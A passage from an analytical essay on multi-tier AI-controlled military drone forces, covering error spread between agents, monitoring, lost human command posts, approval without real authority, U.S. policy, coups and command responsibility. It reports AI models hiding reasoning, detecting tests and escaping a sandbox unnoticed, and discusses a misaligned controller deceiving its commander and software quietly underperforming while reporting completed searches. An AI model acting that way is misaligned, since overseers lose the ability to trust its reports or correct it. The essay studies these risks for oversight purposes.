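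*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared structures directly by testing 260 combinations of model, task and structure with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The table shows the average success rate and how often two kinds of error occurred. An omission is a failure to use information the team already had, and a coordination failure is a misread message, a clash over tasks or a disagreement about the current state of the work.

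| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Omissions | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% | None possible |
| Independent | Separately, with their answers simply joined together | 37.0% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Decentralised | By debating as equals | 47.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Centralised | Under an orchestrator that checks their work | 46.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
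| Hybrid | Under an orchestrator, with direct links to each other | 45.2% | Not given | 12.4% |

The orchestrator reduced omissions, but on average its teams completed no more tasks than a single agent did. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked the inventory and a third made the item, although a single agent could do all of this in three quick steps. Messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for the task.

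A coastal search resembles the financial task because each group can search its own stretch. Following a truck from one area to another is more like the planning task. A drone force needs many aircraft in different places, but it doesn't necessarily need many planners. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Their best models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's, so a single current model would pass that threshold on more tasks.

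Kim and colleagues' best-known figures, error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, estimate the extra computing that coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, at 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%. The teams had at most nine agents and one level of orchestration, so the study did not test anything close to four handoffs in a row.

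A central orchestrator can also spread errors. In the experiments and simulations of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors reached the whole team quickly when the agents communicated through a hub or had many links, and more slowly in decentralised teams. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because a hub can filter out its workers' errors while passing on its own. A carrier that compares its leaders' reports might detect that two groups counted the same truck, but if it misinterprets its own task, it sends 18 aircraft to do the wrong thing.

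Not every failure starts with an error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can arise between controllers that all work as designed, much as the robot in the maze took the longer route although both of its policies did their tasks perfectly. Better leaders would not prevent such an accident, so somebody has to test the whole force.

### Sending the original order to every tier

One clear advantage of software over a human chain of command is that it can attach the human commander's exact words to every task. An order of 200 words takes up little more than a kilobyte. Error-detecting codes would reveal accidental changes, and the commander's digital signature would reveal deliberate ones. The U.S. Army wants soldiers to remember the intent of the commander two echelons up, while a drone at the bottom of the hypothetical force could store an order from four handoffs up.

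*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests what happens without such a copy. A first model receives a task and can refuse it, pass it on unchanged or alter it, for example by splitting it, rewording its purpose or leaving out sensitive context. In some experiments, the first model is also under time pressure. The second model can also refuse, but it sees only the instruction it receives, not the original task or the first model's reasoning. The drone groups that each unknowingly helped to track a family in the earlier example were in the same position. If their software had also received the original order to search the coast, it could at least have compared that order with its own instructions.

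Human organisations can get a similar benefit from a second line of communication. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used a later version of Williamson's model to simulate organisations with 3 to 11 levels, and examined dual hierarchies, mentoring and closer ties between superiors and subordinates as ways to reduce loss of control. These all take up people's time, whereas a drone force needs almost no resources to send an extra copy of a short text.

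Copying an order preserves its words but not how they should be interpreted. If the order says "fast boats" without giving a speed, no tier will know what speed was meant. The drone still needs a task from its leader, because the original order doesn't say which strip to fly. If the task seems to conflict with the order, the drone has to determine whether the leader misunderstood the order or adapted it sensibly to new circumstances. Questions about such conflicts could become a nuisance, because if each of the 60 drones has a 1% chance of detecting a conflict that isn't there, about 45% of orders would produce at least one false alarm.

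If the human changes the order while one group is out of contact, that group would check its tasks against an outdated copy. Numbering the versions would show which one applies, but only after the link returns. An enemy who captured any drone could also read the whole plan. Giving the full order only to the carriers and group leaders would cut the number of airborne copies from 76 to 16, but the lowest-tier drones would then have nothing to compare their tasks against.

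### Shared errors among copies

Group leaders that run the same program tend to interpret an order the same way, which makes them predictable but also means they can all misread it at the same time. Suppose each of the 12 group leaders misreads an order 5% of the time. The table compares independent errors, identical errors and a mixture in which a common fault causes four out of five misreadings.

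| | Independent | Mostly shared | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of leaders that are wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 46% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that all 12 are wrong | About 1 in 4 quadrillion | 4% | 5% |

The average number of errors is the same for both forces, so a test that counted only that would show no difference. An operation is more likely to be completely correct with identical leaders (95% compared with 54%), which might make them the better choice for a search. But if the order defines which vehicles the drones may attack, a 5% chance that every group has the wrong definition is far worse than frequent mistakes by single groups, which the carriers might notice.

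A majority vote also can't correct errors that all the voters share, just as approval from three copies of one program wouldn't catch that program's mistakes. If a carrier followed the majority of three leaders that were each wrong 5% of the time, it would be wrong at most 0.7% of the time with independent errors but 5% of the time with identical ones, and the leaders' agreement would look like confirmation.

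*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for a team whose hub checks its members' work. If each of n members makes an error with probability p and the hub detects a fraction d of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If 12 leaders each have a 5% error rate, a checker that detects 80% of errors reduces the chance of at least one undetected error from 46% to 11%. This calculation assumes that the leaders' errors are independent and that the detection rate stays about the same. A checker that ran the same model as the leaders would probably accept the misreadings it would have made itself, so its detection rate could be close to zero for errors that affect all 12.

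The same reasoning changes the result for a vertical chain. With α at 0.95 and independent errors, 81% of the intent survives four handoffs. But if the controller, carrier, leader and drone all run the same model and misread the same phrases, an order that the first interprets correctly will be clear to the others as well. If their errors coincided completely, 95% of orders would survive. Williamson's formula may underestimate how much intent survives in a chain of identical programs. If such a chain did fail, though, probably no tier would flag the error.

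Real leaders would fall somewhere between the extremes. Their positions and camera images differ, and language models usually choose words with some randomness, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Human leaders don't err independently either, since twelve staff sergeants have had much the same training, though their careers have differed since. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that failures in groups of agents often mirror those of human teams but can be more common, because language models and people think differently.

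Using different models in different groups should make their errors less alike, but it can also make some groups worse. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. The centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the strong model, while the decentralised teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. These scores don't measure whether the mixed teams shared fewer errors, which matters most to a designer of drone groups. An easier precaution is to use a different kind of checker, such as an ordinary program that tests coordinates and times, or a person.

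### What summaries leave out

Information flows upward through the same tiers, which have to filter out most of it because one person can't watch video from 72 searching aircraft. Tullock and Downs were as interested in reports as in orders, because officials choose what to pass on. A group leader doesn't have an official's career incentives, but it still has to omit information, and uncertainty is one of the easiest things to leave out.

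Suppose image software labels 20 objects on the coast as trucks, each with 70% confidence. If the leaders pass up only the labels, the human's map shows 20 trucks. If the confidence figures are accurate and the errors are independent, there are probably about 14 trucks, and almost certainly between 10 and 18. If the errors have a common cause, such as a type of farm trailer that the software always mislabels as a truck, the range is much wider. Sending the confidence figure with each label would take only a few extra bytes, but the map would also have to display it in a form a busy person could use.

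Repetition can create false certainty as well. Suppose that, before any reports, there is a 50% chance that a truck is at a certain place. Two aircraft then each report one there with 70% confidence. If the reports are independent, together they justify a confidence of about 84%. But if the second aircraft only repeated the first one's report, the right figure is still 70%. By the time both reports have passed through two carriers, the mission controller may have no way to tell whether they were independent. Each report would need a label that identifies the original image, and every tier would have to keep that label in its summary.

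Software agents sometimes accept reports too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case study in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the evidence they had received had any substance. In another case, agents that criticised each other's work suppressed a correct minority view. Single cases can't show how common these failures are, but both could happen in a drone force, the first between tiers and the second between leaders that compare sightings.

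Each tier also reports on its own performance. A group leader can accurately report that its aircraft flew every strip, even though trees hid a third of the ground. The carrier then reports three completed areas, and the controller reports a completed coast. Under the information-hiding rule in feudal learning, no tier above the leader would receive information about the trees. If training also rewarded the leader for completed searches, the leader would have learned to favour whatever definition of "completed" was easiest to meet.

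*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the monitor in a chain of agents is often another agent, which also needs monitoring. It says at least one point in the chain must check against an independent source. In the coastal search, the 72 searching aircraft fly 2,880 legs of 1 km each, and a person could check the original images from a random sample of them. If the reports on 5% of the legs are wrong, a random sample of 59 legs has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong report. The sample covers only 2% of the search, but the leaders must not be able to predict which legs the person will choose.

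### Monitoring software that may detect the monitor

Calvo and Wellisz's result depends on subordinates not knowing when someone is checking them, a condition that recent language models may not meet. The main evidence comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December 2026. AISI tested the most capable general-purpose models, mostly before their release, and did not study drones. Its findings apply to a drone force only to the extent that the force uses similar models.

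AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

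One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns mental arithmetic and can evade monitoring?"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

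Another test put a monitor in a position like that of a ground station that sees what a carrier does but not why. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while the monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

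The models also often considered whether they were in a test. In one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A drone force's good behaviour in an announced trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Random checks during ordinary operations would be better, provided that the drones can't tell from their messages that they are being checked.

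In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also found that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. They call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

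The models on small drones might be easier to monitor than this suggests, because smaller models are usually weaker and more likely to need to write out their steps to solve a hard problem. But someone would still have to read those steps. If each of the 12 group leaders made a new plan every minute and wrote 500 words about it, the force would produce 6,000 words a minute. Keeping up would take 24 people, each reading 250 words a minute. Another model would have to do most of the reading, and if it were a copy of the one on the drones, it might miss the same errors.

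AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Some failures of a drone force are hard to hide. For example, an aircraft that leaves its area shows up on radar, whatever its software reports. But if a group leader passes on nine sightings and omits the tenth, someone can detect the omission only by comparing its report with the original images.

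## Which human posts disappear, and what those people did

People have to check a drone force's reports, and one purpose of the software layers is to reduce the number of people needed. How many posts disappear depends on how much the software does, what the force replaces and which jobs are counted.

### Posts in three versions of the 76-aircraft force

An army could staff the hypothetical force of 76 aircraft in three ways. In a piloted force, every aircraft has its own pilot. A staff sergeant leads each of the 12 groups, a lieutenant commands each of the 4 carriers and its groups, and a captain commands the lieutenants and reports to the commander at the top. In a supervised force, the aircraft fly themselves and software divides the work within each group, but the sergeants, lieutenants and captain stay. In a single-commander force, one human gives orders to the mission controller, and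 software fills all 17 leadership positions.

| Post | Piloted | Supervised | Single commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff sergeants | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Lieutenants | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Captain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Commander at the top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **People who fly or give orders** | **94** | **18** | **1** |
| Maintainers | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Planners and people who set limits | 2 | 4 | 4 |
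| Software testers and people who check reports | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Everyone** | **115** | **44** | **29** |

The numbers of pilots and leaders follow from the structure, but the numbers of support staff are guesses, with one maintainer for every four aircraft. If the sergeants and lieutenants flew the 16 leading aircraft themselves, the piloted force would need 16 fewer pilots.

Replacing the pilots with software removes 76 posts and keeps every leader in place. Replacing the leaders as well removes only 17 more, but leaves no one between the commander and the drones. The single-commander force has about 1% as many people flying or giving orders as the piloted force, but a quarter as many people overall.

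Many of these posts would never have existed. The Jiutian has no crewed predecessor, and the Pentagon wants its orchestrator partly because it could not find a pilot for every drone it plans to buy. Ukraine's front-line units, however, already have a pilot for each drone in flight, so software that flew the drones would replace people. If an army disbanded an infantry company to pay for the 76 aircraft, 17 leaders would lose their posts, but none would if it kept the company and added the aircraft.

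That difference matters a lot for soldiers' careers, but less for who can stop an unlawful order. If an army with 100 companies added 100 drone forces, each with a single commander, it would have as many captains and sergeants as before, but half of its units would have no human leaders below the commander.

Some new posts are appearing. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and wants it partly operational by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a 4 December deadline for telling the armed services how to create career fields for robotics. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that legal review can run alongside development. Consulting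 them would be optional. These people would influence what drones do, but they would work far from the battle and mostly before it.

### Where the people in the middle might go

One forecast is that intermediate commanders will disappear because they have no time to act. In the earlier planning example, a group leader replans every minute and an aircraft every five seconds, so a sergeant who had to approve each change would slow the group down. Approval also requires a radio link, and an army whose drones stop when the enemy jams that link may lose to an army whose drones can continue without it.

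An example already exists at the lowest level of command. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes the drones, said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". No pilot chose whom to attack, but people still selected the target area and launched the drones, so the attack is not evidence that an army can do without officers.

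Speed is also a weaker reason to replace people at higher levels of command. A carrier in the same planning example replans every 12 minutes, which gives a lieutenant time to read a plan and object to it. The need for speed could therefore eliminate the pilots' posts, and perhaps the sergeants', while leaving the lieutenants and the captain with useful work.

A second forecast is that officers will decide earlier. The day before a mission, a captain can simulate a plan, ask a lawyer about it and set limits on where the drones may go and what they may do, none of which a sergeant can do under fire. The U.S. Air Force already grants some authority in advance for particular conditions, and mission command depends on superiors stating the purpose and then not interfering. On this view, the software takes over the rapid decisions people make while tired and frightened, which are the part of command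 they do worst.

Circumstances can change after people have set the limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The officer approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones should look for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it. A lieutenant on the scene could decide, or call the attack off.

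Moving decisions earlier also means that fewer people make them. If the same four people wrote the limits for 100 drone forces, they would do part of the work of 1,700 junior leaders. They could do it more carefully, but a mistake in one rule would affect all 100 forces, while a sergeant's mistake affects one group.

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) make a third forecast, that AI will come to direct human soldiers too. Military planners usually imagine "centaurs", teams in which humans direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke expect more "minotaurs", teams in which AI controls, supervises or commands people. They argue that AI has advanced faster at planning and identifying targets than robots have at moving through rubble or handling objects, so armies will find it easier to automate an officer's planning than a private's physical work.

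Civilian employers already use software to direct workers. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. It also assigns goods to wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers could not find them without it. Logistics software chooses many truck drivers' routes and monitors how they drive. Sparrow and Henschke expect military stores to adopt similar systems, and they think armies will sometimes have a moral duty to have AI direct soldiers if it prevents friendly fire and keeps more of them alive.

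They also point out that flying is an exception, because an aircraft doesn't have to cross mud or pick anything up. Software can therefore replace both the pilot and the officer in a drone force. The people most likely to work under software are the 19 maintainers, who might get instructions from the mission controller on which aircraft to rearm first. Better robots would weaken this forecast even on the ground.

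Ray Ramos, a former U.S. Army Ranger, disagrees with giving AI such authority in close combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from a mistake in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts fitted their reports. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos would still leave the decision to a person, because it is hard to tell children, civilians and hidden fighters apart without judging their intentions, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

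The case supports Sparrow and Henschke as much as it supports Ramos, since an experienced human with good information made the wrong choice, though it doesn't show that software would have chosen better. It also suggests that the answer depends on the place. The 76-aircraft force could encounter both kinds of place, with open water on one side of the coast and villages on the other.

### Approving a plan and deciding on it

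In a single-commander force, a human may still approve the software's plans but have little say in them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) describes how this can happen in companies. A manager who has formal authority to choose a project but knows too little about the options will usually accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation, which gives the subordinate real authority over the choice.

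In their model, the superior learns enough to choose independently with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior chooses the plan that suits the superior best. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's recommendation, if there is one. The subordinate therefore makes the real choice in a share of cases equal to

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the commander of the drone force needs ten minutes to understand a carrier's plan well enough to propose a different one. In the earlier example, the four carriers together produce a new plan every three minutes. The commander can study at most 30% of them, so E is 0.3. If the software always has a recommendation, e is 1, and the software has real authority over the other 70% even though a human approved every plan. If each carrier had its own lieutenant, each lieutenant would receive a plan every 12 minutes and could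 study all of them.

Good results would not show that the commander was deciding. Let B be the value of the plan the commander would have chosen, and α the share of that value that the software's favourite plan delivers on average. The expected value is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With α at 0.95, this comes to 96.5% of B. The force would perform almost as well as one whose commander studied everything, even though the software had made most of the choices. If α is 0.95 because one plan in 20 is worthless to the commander and the rest are ideal, a worthless plan would still get through about every hour and a half.

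Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Both would be common in a drone force. They also found that leaving subordinates alone can help, because people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good plans. That benefit is doubtful for software, which doesn't become discouraged. However, a program trained with approval as its reward might learn to propose whatever gets approved quickly.

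An approver needs independent information as well as time. If everything the commander knows about the coast comes from the mission controller, an hour of study may not reveal a better plan. An army could measure how well commanders catch bad plans by inserting flawed ones at random during exercises and counting how many they rejected. Someone who rejected 30% of the flawed plans would have about as much real authority as the commander in the example, whatever the rules required. The commander could still halt the whole force when something seemed wrong, a power that the model leaves out.

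On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a U.S. congressional hearing that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack on their own.

### What U.S. policy requires of the human

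The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum number of people between the commander and the weapon, so a force with a single commander could comply.

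Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level varies with the circumstances. A missile-defence gun on a ship at sea and a drone over a town do call for different amounts of supervision, but such a flexible standard gives an officer little help in objecting that an arrangement has too few people in it.

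Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If the commander picks out one formation of tanks, the drones that attack it may be semi-autonomous. If the commander orders the force to attack any tank on the coast, the drones are autonomous, because tanks in general are not a specific target group. The directive defines an operator as a person, so selection by the mission controller, which is software, doesn't count as selection by an operator, however many tiers of software pass it down.

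Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include human-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon keeps its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it stops or requests an operator's input if it can't. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. That could be a heavy burden for software that learns, because Wood and Hamilton note that testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

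How far up the tiers the directive applies is less certain. It covers only weapon systems. A mission controller that assigns targets to armed drones probably counts as part of one, but planning software that only recommends targets to people is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A reviewer who examined only the drones would miss most of the decisions in a tiered force.

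The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 directive's two reviews as current, and no new text seems to have become public since. Congress may add its own rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had put a provision in the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. If "authority" means only formal authority, a commander who approves plans without time to read them would satisfy the provision.

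### What junior commanders do besides passing on orders

Sergeants and lieutenants do more than relay orders, so replacing them would change more than the cost. They know things their superiors don't, such as which boats on a stretch of coast belong to fishermen. They can ask what an order means before carrying it out. They can delay, for example by reporting that a platoon will not be ready until morning, which gives the superior time to reconsider. They can refuse an unlawful order, and they can testify later about what happened.

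Software can do parts of this. A drone's camera records more than a soldier remembers, and designers can program software to ask questions. But the people who control the force usually control its logs and can classify or delete them, whereas a soldier can go to an inspector, a court or a newspaper without being asked. In the piloted force, 94 people would know something about an unlawful attack, while in the single-commander force the only person sure to know might be the one who ordered it. Sending signed copies of the logs to an office outside the chain of command would help if someone there read them.

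Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, did several of these things at My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. He landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians, arranged for other helicopters to fly the civilians out, and reported the killing by radio and in person, which led commanders to call a halt. No one had assigned him to supervise the soldiers. The protection came from having many people present who could see what was happening and act on their own judgment.

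Having several people pass an order down also creates more chances for someone to refuse it. Suppose the commander of the supervised force gives an unlawful order, and the captain, each lieutenant and each sergeant independently has a 10% chance of refusing it. The order reaches a given group only if all three people above that group obey, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or about 73%. On average, about 27% of the groups would never receive the order, whereas every group would receive it in the single-commander force with software that always obeys.

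An order can still be carried out after someone refuses it, however. In May 1989, Maj. Gen. Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned Xu, and the army entered the city under other officers. Real refusals are also far from independent. Soldiers may obey because everyone around them does, or find the courage to refuse once somebody else has.

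### A check on coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that these people matter for more than single attacks. Anyone trying to seize a country illegally has so far needed many helpers, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running. Any of them can refuse, warn the public or join the other side. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI can do the soldiers' and officials' work, plotters no longer need their consent.

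They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone who develops or modifies the systems could give them a secret loyalty that takes effect later. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Adding tiers eliminates more human posts. A thousand piloted forces would need 94,000 people to fly their 76,000 aircraft or give orders. A thousand forces with one commander each would need 1,000 people. If the army then added a layer of controllers above those commanders and removed the commanders too, one person could direct all thousand forces. Recursive delegation has no built-in limit, because each new layer treats the one below as another set of subordinates.

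An AI system that sought power for itself would benefit in the same way. A misaligned mission controller could misdirect all 76 aircraft in its force. In a supervised force, it would have to work through a captain, lieutenants and sergeants, who might notice that the orders made no sense. Without those people, the controller would only have to deceive the commander.

The maintainers would remain, 19,000 of them across a thousand forces. Drones stop flying within hours if nobody recharges or rearms them, so the maintainers could act as a check on a coup, but only if they knew about it. If they received instructions from software, as in Sparrow and Henschke's forecast, they might know as little about the purpose of their work as the truck drivers who carried Ukraine's drones into Russia. A coup might also succeed before any drone needed recharging or rearming.

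Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard against coups and atrocities. Powell and Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. Soldiers carried out many of them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give what they believed were real electric shocks, up to the highest level. Many soldiers at My Lai also obeyed orders to kill civilians. An army of drones that reliably refused to take part in a coup would be safer than an army of human soldiers.

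Human refusal can be useful even if it is rare. A plotter who needs thousands of people has to worry about which of them will reveal the plot, and that uncertainty may prevent some coups from being attempted. Lists of coups don't include these cases. With drones, the plotter could test the software's obedience beforehand.

### Software that refuses

An official who gives an illegal order today depends on other people to carry it out, and those people have their own legal duties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that take over such work to have legal duties too, and they think the law could impose these without giving an agent the rights of a person. They propose that designers make AI agents obey the law even when their users order otherwise, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals whenever it was useful.

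In some respects, software would be better at refusing than soldiers are. It has no family or career that a commander could threaten. Testers could give it thousands of unlawful orders before deployment. Every copy would respond in much the same way, so a commander could not simply pass a refused order to a more obedient subordinate.

That uniformity is also the main weakness. If the shared program fails to recognise one kind of unlawful order, no copy will refuse it. A commander who controls the software could also remove the refusal with an update, which is impossible with a human sergeant. Refusal would therefore need the same protection as the drones' other limits, through a separate check on each aircraft that only an authority outside the chain of command could change. Davidson and colleagues likewise want several groups to share control over the most powerful systems, so that no leader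 can alter the systems' loyalties alone.

Governments may resist giving such control to a company. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company might not breach that rule by training a model to refuse some orders before the government buys it, since the government could test the model and learn about the refusals. But the rule gives the government a reason to prefer models that refuse less, and it leaves open who should protect the refusals from the government itself.

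The software would also have to recognise unlawful orders accurately. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it would refuse about eleven, and about ten of those refusals would be mistakes, so commanders would soon want a way to override them. The software might work better if it sent suspect orders to a military lawyer who does not report to the commander. This would restore one of the human posts, and it would delay about ten lawful orders for every unlawful one it caught.

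The lawfulness of many orders depends on facts that a drone cannot observe. Whether an attack on a bridge would cause too much harm to civilians depends on the bridge's military value and on who is near it. A sergeant often doesn't know these facts either. Human subordinates have a duty to refuse mainly when an order is plainly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and a program could start by refusing the same narrow class of orders.

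A refusal is useful as a check only if someone learns of it. Software trained to avoid harmful tasks might do one badly without telling anyone, instead of refusing openly. A group leader that did this might search half its area and report a completed search. The commander would lose the chance to reconsider the order, and nobody else would learn there had been a reason to object. A camera fault or a captured drone could produce the same report.

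Human soldiers also do this when they aim high or go slowly on a patrol they think pointless. A sergeant who knows the platoon may notice. To notice it in software, testers would have to compare many matched tasks. Suppose the software properly completed 90% of ordinary searches but only 80% of those its training had made it reluctant to do. Testers would need about 200 independent results of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also need to guess which kinds of orders might cause the reluctance.

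### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Commanders have a reason to supervise their subordinates because the law holds them responsible for crimes they fail to stop. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes superiors responsible for failing to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress a subordinate's breach of the treaties. It applies if they knew about the breach or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know the rules and to report violations.

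Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, turns this into criminal liability under three main conditions. First, the commander must have had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces that committed the crime, and the crime must have resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. Second, the commander must have known of the crime, or should have known in the circumstances. Third, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for prosecution. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but its courts have convicted commanders on similar grounds since the Second World War.

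Both articles assume that a subordinate has done something wrong. Most crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, and the court can try only human beings. If a mission controller sends drones against people who are surrendering, the software has committed no crime in that sense, so the commander may not be responsible for failing to prevent one. The commander also can't refer the software for prosecution. Retraining it or taking it out of service might count as repressing the violation, but the treaties' drafters had people in mind.

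The gap is narrower than it looks. A commander who knows that the drones attack surrendering soldiers and sends them out again could be guilty directly, as the person who used the weapon. If the software makes a mistake that a careful pilot would also have made, there may be no crime, whichever of them made it. The difficult cases lie between these, such as when test reports showed that the drones sometimes failed to recognise surrender, but the commander never read them. If human soldiers had committed murders that the commander should have known about, Article 28 could apply. With software, prosecutors would usually have to prove that the commander had intent and knowledge, which is much harder when the fault is negligence.

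Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law fails to capture this kind of warfare because it governs human decisions, and wants rules that reach beyond individual intent. A state can already be responsible for its armed forces' acts without proof that any one person intended them. Lawmakers could also treat the drones' acts as those of a subordinate under command responsibility, or create an offence of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon. The White House memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties. U.S. Army policy more broadly makes commanders responsible for everything their command does, but an army can hold a commander responsible by removing them from their post instead of putting them on trial.

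Effective control is also harder to prove when a commander has formal authority without real authority. A defence lawyer could argue that a commander who had three minutes to review a plan that took ten to understand did not control the force. A prosecutor could answer that the commander chose to use a force that no one could supervise. If courts rejected the prosecutor's argument, armies could reduce their officers' legal risk by giving them less time and information. In a supervised force, the captain, lieutenants and sergeants might each have to explain what they knew and did. If the force had a single commander, the court could question that officer, but the other witnesses would be developers, testers and people who set limits, and they did not command the drones.
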